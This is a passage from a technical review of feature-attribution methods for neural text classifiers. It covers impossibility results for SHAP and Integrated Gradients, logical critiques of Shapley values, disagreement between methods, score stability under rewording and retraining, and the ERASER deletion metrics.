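The feature scores 2 in all three cases because each function goes from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input. Yet a small increase in the feature raises the output in one case, lowers it in another and leaves it unchanged in the third. If the baseline is an average over many inputs, one can change the functions at points far from 2 until the averages agree too.

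Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to answer "rising" or "falling". The score is 2 in both cases, so the rule must give the answer "rising" with the same probability *p* for the steady rise and the later fall. The answer is then right with probability *p* for the steady rise and 1 − *p* for the fall. These add up to 1 for every *p*, as they would if the user tossed a coin without looking at the scores. In the theorem, "no better than guessing" means that, for any rule, the worst-case rates of correct answers on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1.

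The model class has to be rich enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but straight lines don't, because a line that is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input can only rise. The 2022 preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* lists Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods the theorem covers. The questions covered by the theorem include how the model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious feature (one it should ignore), and which change would move the output in the direction a person wants (algorithmic recourse).

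Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a method can be both complete and linear and still be useless for the question at hand. The two properties are compatible, since both are among Shapley's four axioms and Shapley values satisfy them. Other theorems show that some desirable properties exclude one another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for rankings of features that rise and fall together.

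The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't give the share of real predictions on which SHAP misleads anyone. A user who knows that a particular network behaves simply around ordinary inputs has information beyond the scores and may do better than random guessing. The theorem also assumes features that vary continuously, which words don't, and the accompanying experiments use tabular data and images.

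Part of the argument carries over to text, because a position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words. In a classifier without interactions, an exact score for "good" is the difference between the output with "good" and the output with whatever stands for its absence. The score doesn't determine what "decent" would do in the same place, just as the table doesn't determine the value at 3. The argument fails for deletion, because the score in such a classifier is exactly the effect of deleting the word. The two can differ only if the classifier has interactions, which *f* has and *g* lacks.

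### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

A separate line of criticism comes from logic and began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). Its central example is easiest to follow in a later paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which describes a decision tree with four yes/no features. The tree outputs 1 only if feature 1 is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes", so it outputs 0 for an input of four "no"s.

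As long as features 2, 3 and 4 stay at "no", the tree outputs 0 whatever the value of feature 1. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the other three.

This happens because the scores use averages. Three of the sixteen possible inputs lead to an output of 1, and all three have feature 1 at "no". Learning only that feature 1 is "no" therefore raises the tree's expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. For this input, however, the other three features already make the value of feature 1 irrelevant.

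*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an even smaller example, with just two features. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. When feature 1 equals 0, the output is −5 if feature 2 is 0 and 3 if feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output but has a SHAP score of 0, while feature 2, which can't change the output when feature 1 is 1, has a score of 1. The average output is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 2 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 therefore adds 1 if it is revealed first and subtracts 1 if it is revealed second, which averages to 0.

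These papers call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. Both words of "not bad" are relevant to the positive label from *f*, because the label needs both. For *g*, only "not" is relevant. "Bad" is therefore a relevant feature with zero importance under *f*, at least when absence means deletion.

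To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This share is high partly because each function has sixteen inputs and one such input is enough for the function to count. Among the roughly 1.05 million combinations of function and input, this happened in about 10 per cent. An irrelevant feature had the single largest score, as in the tree above, in about one combination out of 630.

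Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (explainable AI), examined decision trees that others had published. In a medical tree, an irrelevant feature got a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs. For one patient, the answer about petechiae, small spots on the skin, was irrelevant but scored −0.14, while vomiting was relevant but scored 0.04. The same problem occurred for 82 of 486 possible inputs in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and for between 11.5 and 33.3 per cent of the tested inputs in five further classifiers built from public datasets. These results show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions, but the models are all small and none reads text, so the percentages don't transfer to a neural text classifier.

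Making the model smoother doesn't help either. Létoffé and colleagues build examples of the same fault in models whose numerical outputs change no faster than a fixed rate, and argue that it can also occur in functions that can be differentiated any number of times.

### What the logical critique assumes

The examples are consistent with the mathematics of Shapley values. The axiom about irrelevant players guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the output for any input, and feature 1 in the four-feature tree does change it for some inputs. When feature 4 is "yes" and the other two are "no", the tree outputs 1 or 0 depending on feature 1. But the examples contradict the common explanation that a feature with no influence on "the prediction" gets zero, if "the prediction" means this output for this input, as many users would read it. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a version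 of that explanation from a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early proponents of Shapley values for classifiers.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature should have an importance score of zero, because no minimal change that flips the label includes it. This is their reply to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The argument is persuasive for a user who wants to know what would change the decision, but less so for one who wants to divide up an average difference in output and understands that this is what Shapley values measure.

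Their definition covers every combination of values, however unlikely, so a single exception among millions makes a set of features insufficient. It depends only on whether the label changes (or, for numerical outputs, whether the change exceeds a chosen threshold), so it does not measure how much each feature contributes. The Shapley values in the examples are calculated as if all feature values were equally likely and all features were independent. The results might differ with other baselines, though Huang and Marques-Silva report that the problems were more frequent in their initial experiments with other baselines.

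For text, which words count as relevant largely depends on the allowed values. If any word in the vocabulary may replace any other, "the" is relevant when swapping it for "terrible" turns a positive review negative. Almost every other word in the review is then relevant too, so the test doesn't help a reader. If words may only be present or absent, as in the toy classifiers, far fewer words are relevant.

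One could also keep Shapley's formula but change its input. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes related measures that might avoid SHAP's drawbacks, though it applies them mainly to database queries. But computing a measure that always gives irrelevant features zero requires determining which features are irrelevant. That problem is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

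### Asking the classifier directly

The simplest way to find out what the classifier does without "bad" is to run it without "bad". One run gives an exact answer and distinguishes *f* from *g*. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach. Once a user has stated the task concretely, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can outperform many more complicated scoring methods.

The user has to know the question in advance, and the number of model runs needed to answer it depends on how broad it is. Deleting each word of an eight-word review takes eight runs, and deleting each pair takes another 28. If any of 30,000 words may replace each word, there are about 240,000 single replacements and some 25 billion double ones, so the user has to sample. If 300 randomly drawn edits all leave the label unchanged, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of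 such edits would change it. This is useful for routine auditing, but the sample can easily miss a rare edit that flips the label, and the result covers only edits drawn in the same way.

### Stating where a score holds

Another reply is to state the range of feature values over which a score holds. In the table of three functions, the function that rises and then falls has a gradient of −1 at 2. This gradient is exactly right for feature values from 1 upwards, and it lets us answer the question that we could not answer from the score of 2. But if we extend it back to the baseline, it predicts an output of 4 there instead of 0.

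*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that no method can satisfy both completeness and a local version of sensitivity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a fixed baseline. Local sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect within some distance of the input. The function that rises and then stays flat shows why the two conflict. If that distance is 0.5, the feature has no effect within it, so local sensitivity requires a score of 0, but completeness requires a score of 2 to account for the change from the baseline.

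For word scores, a natural way to state the range they cover is the number of words deleted. The deletion scores for *f* are exact for reviews with one word missing, but their sum overstates the effect of deleting both words. Scores meant to cover a wider range therefore also need an error figure. With equal weights, LIME gives *f* and *g* the same scores, but its fitted sum is exactly right for *g* and wrong on all four reviews for *f*. A user shown this error would have known that the scores fit *f* poorly. An error figure has limits, because someone must still decide which altered texts belong in the range, and the average error can be small even when the error on the text that matters is large.

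### Scoring phrases and interactions

The remaining option is to record what the word scores leave out. For two words *i* and *j*, with some set *S* of other words present, the interaction is

*v*(*S* with both) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*),

where *v* is the classifier's output. With no other words around, this gives 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6 for *f* and 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 for *g*. If the display shows the effect of each word alone, the interaction and the score of the empty review, the reader can reconstruct all four outputs.

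Treating "not bad" as a single unit takes less computation but recovers less information. Removing the whole phrase lowers the output by 2 under both classifiers, so the phrase score alone can't distinguish them and has to appear with scores for its parts. Hierarchical methods provide both by grouping words into phrases and phrases into larger ones, with a score at each level. A program can merge neighbouring pieces step by step, or start from the full text and split it where the two sides interact least. For 100 words, a tree that joins two pieces at a time has 199 nodes, which is manageable for a computer but a lot for a person to read. Phrases made only of neighbouring words also miss an interaction between distant words unless the phrase includes everything between them.

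Yan, He and Gui (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, argue for going beyond words, because highlighted words in a long review don't show how the classifier weighed the praise against the complaints to reach one label. They say that methods by Singh, Murdoch and Yu, by Chen, Zheng and Ji, and by Jin and colleagues detect interactions, but can only pick out stretches of text and mostly deal with single sentences. Their system groups sentences by topic and gives each a label. For a six-sentence film review, the explanation traces the negative label to general remarks about an awful film and to complaints about the acting and an inconsistent plot. They report that the system is about as accurate as leading classifiers and that people understood its explanations better than those of other interpretable classifiers. However, the explanation is built into the classifier,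 so using this approach to explain a classifier already in use would mean replacing it.

The number of word groups limits the use of interaction scores for an existing classifier. A 100-word review has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Most displays would show only pairs and average each pair's interaction over the other words, which can hide interactions among three or more words, just as single-word scores can hide interactions between two. If two words have an interaction of +4 without a third word and −4 with it, the average over these two contexts is 0, the same as for two words that never interact.

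## How much do the scores depend on the method, the wording and the training run?

A word-importance display might highlight "charming" in a film review that a classifier has labelled positive. If someone then runs a different scoring method on the review, corrects a typo in it, or retrains the classifier from a new random start, the label may stay positive while "film" now gets the highest score. The user can't tell from the display alone whether one of the two highlights is wrong, whether they measure different things, or whether the classifier now responds differently to the words.

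### Different methods on the same prediction

Researchers mostly use two measures of agreement between sets of scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two methods rank the words. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The Jaccard index compares only the two methods' lists of top words. It is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of four words that share two words have a Jaccard index of 2/6, or 0.33.

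Neely and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanation methods often disagree when applied to language models. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods on four tasks and, according to Sarpong and Commey, found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Two displays can look different even when their rank correlation is high. For the toy review "not bad", every method in the earlier comparison ranks "not" above "bad", so the rank correlation between any two of them is 1. But deletion gives "bad" a score of 3 and Shapley values give it 0, so only the deletion display would colour it.

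More recent work shows that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion about large language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on the same words of the question as the answer does. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), answered multiple-choice questions and then explained their answers in sentences. The researchers scored the words of each question once for the answer and once for the explanation, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

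On a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation for the larger model was 0.18 with LIME scores and 0.42 with scores from a version of Integrated Gradients. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.22 and 0.39. The smaller model therefore looks more consistent than the larger one under LIME but less consistent under Integrated Gradients. The same reversal occurs on both of the other datasets for which Admoni and colleagues report all four figures.

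Admoni and colleagues also had each model write five explanations per question and ranked the five by how well they matched the answer. Across 10,880 questions, the LIME and Integrated Gradients rankings had the same top explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five items would also agree on the top item one time in five, and their top threes would overlap by three fifths on average. The figures therefore give no sign of agreement beyond chance, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Noise may be part of the reason, since LIME used only 500 damaged copies of each text.

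Improvements didn't carry over between the methods either. When the researchers trained the larger model to write explanations that scored as consistent under LIME, the average correlation under LIME rose from 0.182 to 0.206. When they used Integrated Gradients to choose the training examples instead, the correlation under LIME stayed at 0.177.

Explanation methods give different results for classifiers as well as for question-answering models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on a model that sorted 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories without any training on those categories. For each abstract, it took the 20 tokens that each method scored highest and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between every pair of methods. The overlap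 was high for categories with a distinctive vocabulary, such as tumours, and much lower for "general pathological conditions". The classifier correctly identified between 75 and 86 per cent of the abstracts in each of the four specific categories, but only 6 per cent of those in the general one.

Disagreement between methods might therefore warn a user that a prediction is doubtful, but five categories are weak evidence for this, and anyone with labelled examples can measure the classifier's accuracy directly. The comparison also ignores whether scores are positive or negative when it selects the top 20 tokens. If one method scores "fever" as strong evidence for a category and another scores it as strong evidence against, the comparison counts them as agreeing on that word.

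### Should different methods agree?

Sarpong and Commey reply that most reported disagreement isn't a fault. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so their scores can be expected to differ. Likewise, the deletion score of 3 and the Shapley value of 0 for "bad" in the toy review are both correct.

They propose several checks before reporting that two methods disagree. The researcher first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, since one may explain a logit and the other a probability, or one may score tokens and the other words. The researcher then compares how each method represents an absent word and which baseline it uses, and finally reruns each method with many more samples or steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error. The methods should be said to disagree only if a gap remains after these checks. Sarpong and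 Commey apply the same reasoning to baselines. Integrated Gradients can give different scores when the baseline changes, and they see this as a problem only if a report omits the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones.

This seems right, and it means that much of the published disagreement isn't evidence that any method is broken. But it doesn't help someone trying to interpret the colours. Admoni and colleagues asked which of two models gives explanations that match its answers, and two respectable methods led them to opposite conclusions. If both are correct, the question has no answer until someone specifies what "important" means. A developer who tries several methods can also choose the one that gives the conclusion they prefer.

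### Scores for classifiers with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that an explanation method might have regardless of the text. They generated meaningless sequences of 20 tokens and gave them random labels. One dataset consisted of full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, with ten random seeds. Because the labels were random, the classifiers performed at chance level on new sequences.

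The researchers then explained 1,000 test sequences with six methods and recorded the position of the top-scored token in each. If position had no effect on the scores, each of the 20 positions would hold the top-scored token about equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. The table gives the results for four of the methods.

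| Method | Full stops and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Different marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average, but more bias towards particular tokens.

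Both the classifier and the scoring method contribute to the bias. Kamp and colleagues conclude that it should come from the method and not from the classifier, because the data contain no signal tied to a position or a token. But although random labels make position useless for predicting the label, the network's output can still depend on position. A network that has learnt nothing useful may react more to its first token than to its tenth, and accurate scores would reflect this. In the table, the plain gradient has a bias of 0.44 for BERT and 0.05 for ModernBERT on the same data, so the classifier matters. The methods also differ on the same classifier, but part of that difference is the legitimate kind that Sarpong and Commey describe.

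The experiment shows that a highlighted word is not necessarily evidence of anything the classifier learnt about the task, because a display that colours the highest-scored word will always colour one.

The biases were much milder in a realistic task. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise texts about causes and effects. Every text consisted of three sentences that were either all causal or all non-causal, and each set of three appeared in all six orders. If one sentence dominates the decision wherever it stands, the top word should fall in the first, second and third place equally often. Both models were almost perfectly accurate. The top words for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, mostly in non-causal texts, where no word signals the label. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with Partition SHAP. (With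 three places instead of 20, these distances aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

They also suggest that a method that differs from all the others is more likely to be biased. In the artificial tasks, the method furthest from the rest also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of dataset and model. This partly follows from arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from an even spread will usually also be furthest from the other methods.

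### Rewording the text

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of rewordings, keeps the method fixed and changes the text. It tests encoders (BERT and RoBERTa) and decoders (Qwen and Llama models). An encoder computes each token's vector from the words on both sides of it and passes the result to a layer that outputs the label. A decoder predicts the next token from the tokens before it. To classify a text with a decoder, the program puts the text into a prompt that asks for the label, then compares the probabilities of the possible label words as the next token.

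The researchers drew 200 texts from each of three collections: short film-review sentences, news items and full-length film reviews. They changed every text in 18 ways, using six types of change at three strengths. Two types imitated typos by swapping or deleting characters. Three others deleted words, shuffled nearby words or replaced words with synonyms, affecting 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the words. The last type was back-translation, which means translating the text into German and back into English. With six models, this makes 64,800 cases. In each case the researchers computed deletion scores before and after the change and checked whether the top word stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it didn't.

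| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Share of labels that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.963 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.968 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.985 |

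On average, the top word changed in 47.0 per cent of cases for the encoders and 12.5 per cent for the decoders. The gap was widest for the full-length reviews, at about 60 per cent against 16 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues compared the top five words instead, the encoders' lists still changed more, with an average Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.62, against 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders.

Flip rates varied greatly with the type of change. Deleting words gave rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling gave 0.692 and 0.221. For typos, the averages imply rates of roughly 0.6 and 0.15. Synonyms and back-translation gave rates of only about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders.

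The researchers report that in their own work on screening for human resources and financial compliance, auditors objected to the encoders' explanations because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag while the flag itself remained. They advise using larger decoders where audits matter, but estimate that computing explanations with the 70-billion-parameter model costs 636 times as much as with BERT.

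### Architecture, size or the way of counting?

The comparison can't show that the decoder architecture itself makes scores more stable, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate architecture from size. Size alone could account for much of the gap, since the flip rate fell from 0.150 in the smaller Llama model to 0.083 in the larger one, and from 0.147 to 0.119 in the corresponding Qwen models. Separating the two effects would require encoders and decoders of equal size that have learnt the same task.

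The flip rate also has a counting problem. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the share of cases in which the most important word changes, but their formula compares that word's position in the text, which can change when other words are deleted. Suppose the tenth word of a 20-word sentence is the most important, and the program deletes two of the other words at random. In about three quarters of cases, at least one deleted word came before the most important word, which then becomes the ninth or eighth word. Comparing positions would count this as a flip even though the same word is still the most important. Shuffling causes the same problem when it moves that word.

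Comparing the words themselves avoids this, but some flips are still unavoidable. When the program deletes 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the words at random, it deletes the top word in roughly a tenth of cases, and another word must then take its place. For the decoders, this could account for about half of the 0.198 flip rate under word deletion.

The reported rates don't show whether the program compared the top words themselves or their positions. If it compared words, replacing the top word with a synonym should count as a flip, and with up to a fifth of the words replaced, one would expect a rate well above 0.03. Comparing positions would explain the low rate for synonyms but not the low rate for translation, because a long review translated into German and back would rarely keep its top word in exactly the same position. The synonym and translation programs may have left many texts unchanged.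 Until someone examines the altered texts, the low rates for these two changes are weak evidence that scores are stable under paraphrase.

RoBERTa's predicted label stayed the same in practically all of its 10,800 cases, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words. A well-trained classifier may be that robust, but a classifier that gives every text the same label would also never change its label. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figures that would rule this out. If the encoders had hardly learnt the tasks, we could learn little from their flip rates about the encoders that companies use.

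Ties could lower the rates for the decoders, because the program picks the leftmost word when several tie for the highest score. If a very confident model's probability for its label stays at exactly 1 whichever word is missing, every score is 0 and the first word always ranks highest, which would look like perfect stability. Zhang and colleagues considered whether confidence could explain their results, but their check of cases with unchanged labels doesn't rule this out, because a model can keep its label with or without ties.

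### When the scores ought to change

A change in the scores isn't always an error. Suppose a classifier outputs 2 for every review containing "superb", "charming" or both, and 0 for all others. In a review with both words, each has a deletion score of 0, because the other word keeps the output at 2. If an editor cuts "superb", the label stays positive, but the score for "charming" rises from 0 to 2. Both sets of scores are exact, and they differ because deleting "charming" now changes the classifier's output.

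The flips in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues are of this kind. They ran the models deterministically wherever possible, so each deletion score accurately measures the effect of deleting a particular word from a particular text. A high flip rate is therefore a property of the classifier, whose most important word often changes between texts that a person would consider nearly the same. The rate can still exaggerate the variation, because it counts the reversal of a near tie the same as a large change. If removing "charming" lowers the probability by 0.031 and removing "superb" lowers it by 0.030, a typo elsewhere can easily reverse their order.

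With LIME and Kernel SHAP, some of the change between rewordings may come from sampling. A user can measure this by running the method several times on the same text with different seeds. If the top word changes as often between those runs as it does between rewordings, the changes between rewordings are not evidence about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues found a flip rate of 0.744 with LIME and 0.589 with deletion for BERT on 180 texts. Sampling noise may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that LIME scores describe how the classifier behaves when many words are missing.

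Gradients can change abruptly even when the output hardly changes. Many networks use units whose output is 0 for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones. If a unit's input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, its output rises by only 0.01, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Both slopes are correct, but a user who reads them as the word's general importance would wrongly conclude that the word went from irrelevant to important.

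If the same classifier, text and settings produce different scores, the method is at fault. When an exact score changes because the text changed, the mistake is assuming that the old score applied to both texts. The user in the audit case had reason to complain either way, because the highlight looked like a reason for the flag, and that reason shouldn't depend on a typo. But a better scoring method might only have confirmed that the classifier itself was that erratic.

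### Changes that someone chooses on purpose

Random typos show how often scores change in ordinary use, but someone who chooses edits deliberately can change the scores more effectively. Ivankay and colleagues showed in 2022 that slight changes to a text can considerably alter the scores from widely used methods without changing the predicted label. All the classifiers and scoring methods they tested were vulnerable. Sarpong and Commey describe similar earlier results for gradient-based scores and attribute them to the jumps in slope.

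These results concern the worst case, so they don't measure how often an honest user will come across such a text. They matter when the writer benefits from the explanation. For example, someone who posts abuse might want a moderator to see an innocent word highlighted.

A classifier's owner may also have a motive to hide discrimination. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real inputs and still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. This is possible because both methods mostly run the model on artificially altered inputs, on which it can behave differently. An outside auditor therefore shouldn't rely on scores alone when the party under audit supplied the model. The auditor could test for discrimination directly by running the model on pairs of realistic texts that differ in one relevant respect.

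### Training the same classifier twice

Companies retrain classifiers regularly, and each training run starts with some random values. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested how much the scores depend on those values. They used four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies to sort by profession. For each combination of encoder and dataset, they trained two classifiers on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random initial values of the layers added to the encoder for classification.

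The two classifiers gave the same label to between 88 and 98 per cent of the test texts. For those texts, the researchers took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens from each classifier and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets.

The next comparison was with an "untrained" model, which kept the encoder of a trained classifier but had random values in the layers on top. It was usually far less accurate than the trained classifier. The table shows the average percentage overlap across all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

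| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

An average overlap index of 65 means that two trained classifiers share nearly four fifths of their top tokens. Two random quarters of a text would have an index of about 14, so the scores for the two classifiers have a lot in common. However, the overlap varied widely. With Integrated Gradients, the index ranged from 35 for RoBERTa on headlines to 82 for the small version of BERT on full film reviews.

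Agreement can be even lower on a single text. One sentence calls a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both classifiers label it positive. The plain gradient's top tokens for one classifier are "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other they are "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" appear on both lists.

Zafar and colleagues treat this as a failure of the methods. They describe the two classifiers as almost functionally equivalent, and functionally equivalent models should get equal scores. But that requirement applies only to models with the same output for every input. Agreement on 95 per cent of labels is a much weaker condition, since the probabilities can still differ, and so can the labels for texts with missing words. Exact Shapley values and exact Integrated Gradients provably give equal scores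 to models that compute the same function, so if either method's scores differ between two classifiers, the classifiers compute different functions.

For Integrated Gradients, that difference may lie only at points between real texts. The toy formulas with 6*ab* and 6*a*²*b* agree on all four reviews, but Integrated Gradients gives the two formulas different scores. For Kernel SHAP, apart from sampling error, the difference must show up in the outputs for texts with some tokens replaced. Running SHAP twice on the same classifier would show how large the sampling error is.

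Zafar and colleagues suggest that word-importance scores may differ between training runs because many texts contain several words that point to the same label. For example, one run may produce a classifier that depends mainly on "superb" and another run one that depends mainly on "charming", although both classifiers label almost every review correctly. Their word-importance scores should then differ.

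Kamp and colleagues measured how much the distribution of top words over positions varied between ten seeds. Their results suggest that the seed matters less when the data contain a clear signal. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.21 to 0.26 for the random labels and 0.03 to 0.15 for the causal texts. But each distribution covers a whole test set and, for the causal texts, only three positions, so two classifiers could have identical distributions and still get different top words for every text.

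The scores apply only to the trained copy that produced the decision. If a company replaces that copy before someone contests the decision, explaining the new copy doesn't answer the complaint, even if both copies give the same label, so the company has to keep the old one. A general claim such as "reviewers' use of 'yarn' makes reviews positive" needs evidence from several copies, and preferably a direct test.

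### What the untrained classifier shows

The results in the right-hand column of the table are harder to dismiss. For the plain gradient, the overlap between a trained classifier and one with random top layers is about as large as the overlap between two trained classifiers. The two figures were within 10 points of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations for the plain gradient, 12 for SmoothGrad, 7 for Integrated Gradients and none for Kernel SHAP.

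Adebayo and colleagues proposed this kind of check for image classifiers in 2018. If the scores stay the same when random values replace what the model has learnt, they can't be explaining it. Sarpong and Commey report that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients passed the check on images, while some methods that modify the backward pass failed.

The text version is a weaker test because it randomizes only the layers on top of the encoder. The encoder has already learnt from huge amounts of text and, depending on the settings, its last two layers may also have been trained on the task. It therefore responds more strongly to some tokens than to others, and it passes these differences to the random layers. This makes a large overlap less surprising than it would be if every layer were random.

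Zafar and colleagues scored words by the norm of the gradient, which has no sign, and this also favours overlap between the trained and untrained classifiers' scores. If "dull" pushes the trained classifier towards "negative" and the untrained one equally strongly towards "positive", it gets the same score from both. Kernel SHAP scores keep their sign, which may be one reason they separate trained from untrained classifiers so much better. On this evidence, a user who wants to know what a text classifier learnt from its training labels should be wary of word colours based on gradient norms.

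Zafar and colleagues report a further result that they find troubling. They removed tokens in order of their scores until the label changed, on the theory that good scores should need few removals. For BERT on film-review sentences with random top layers, SHAP needed 26 per cent of the tokens and a random order needed 49 per cent. So SHAP scores beat random scores even for a model that had not learnt the task. But this is what one would hope for. An untrained model still computes its output from the words, and a method that describes the model accurately should find the words that affect it. The result is a reason to compare such figures with those for an untrained model before crediting them to learning, which is what Zafar and colleagues recommend. (Whether removing words is a sound test at all is the subject of the next section.)

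### What a user can infer from stability

A program that always highlights the first word of a text would be stable but give no information about any classifier. Its flip rate would be near zero under typos and synonyms, and it would highlight the same word after every retraining. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a model's explanations can be consistent and misleading.

Averaging the scores over nearby inputs is also an easy way to make them more stable. It lowers max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest change in the scores for any input within a given distance of the original. The averaged scores may be useful, but they describe a set of nearby texts, and a user who contests the decision on one text may care about the detail that the averaging removed.

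A flip rate is more informative when compared with a case in which the scores should change. A developer could correct typos in 100 reviews and, separately, replace the word in each review that direct tests show to be decisive. Scores that reflect the classifier's behavior should change after the replacements but stay mostly the same after the corrections, provided that the classifier's responses to the words also stay mostly the same. The program that always highlights the first word passes the typo test but fails the replacement test.

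If "charming" ranks highest with two different methods, after ten harmless rewordings and in three retrained copies, it is a good candidate for a direct test. The developer can replace it with "pleasant" or "dull" in other reviews and check whether the label changes. If the top word changes every time, the scores may still be exact for each text and each copy, but the developer shouldn't treat any one of them as a rule about the classifier.

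## Can deleting words show whether the scores are right?

If a method scores words correctly, deleting its top words should change the classifier's output more than deleting words at random. A deletion test checks whether this happens, without anyone having to judge which words should matter. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) say in *ERASER* that most automatic evaluations of faithfulness work this way.

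### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. It came with two measures that researchers still use. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicts for text *x*, and let *r* be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

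sufficiency score = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the classifier becomes less confident in its prediction without the selected words. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected words can support the prediction on their own. Either score can be negative if the classifier becomes more confident on the shortened text.

The toy classifier *f* gives an empty review a score of 0, "not" −1, "bad" −3 and "not bad" 2. With these scores in place of probabilities, the measures for "not bad" are:

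| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 2 − (−3) = 5 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| "bad" | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| both | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

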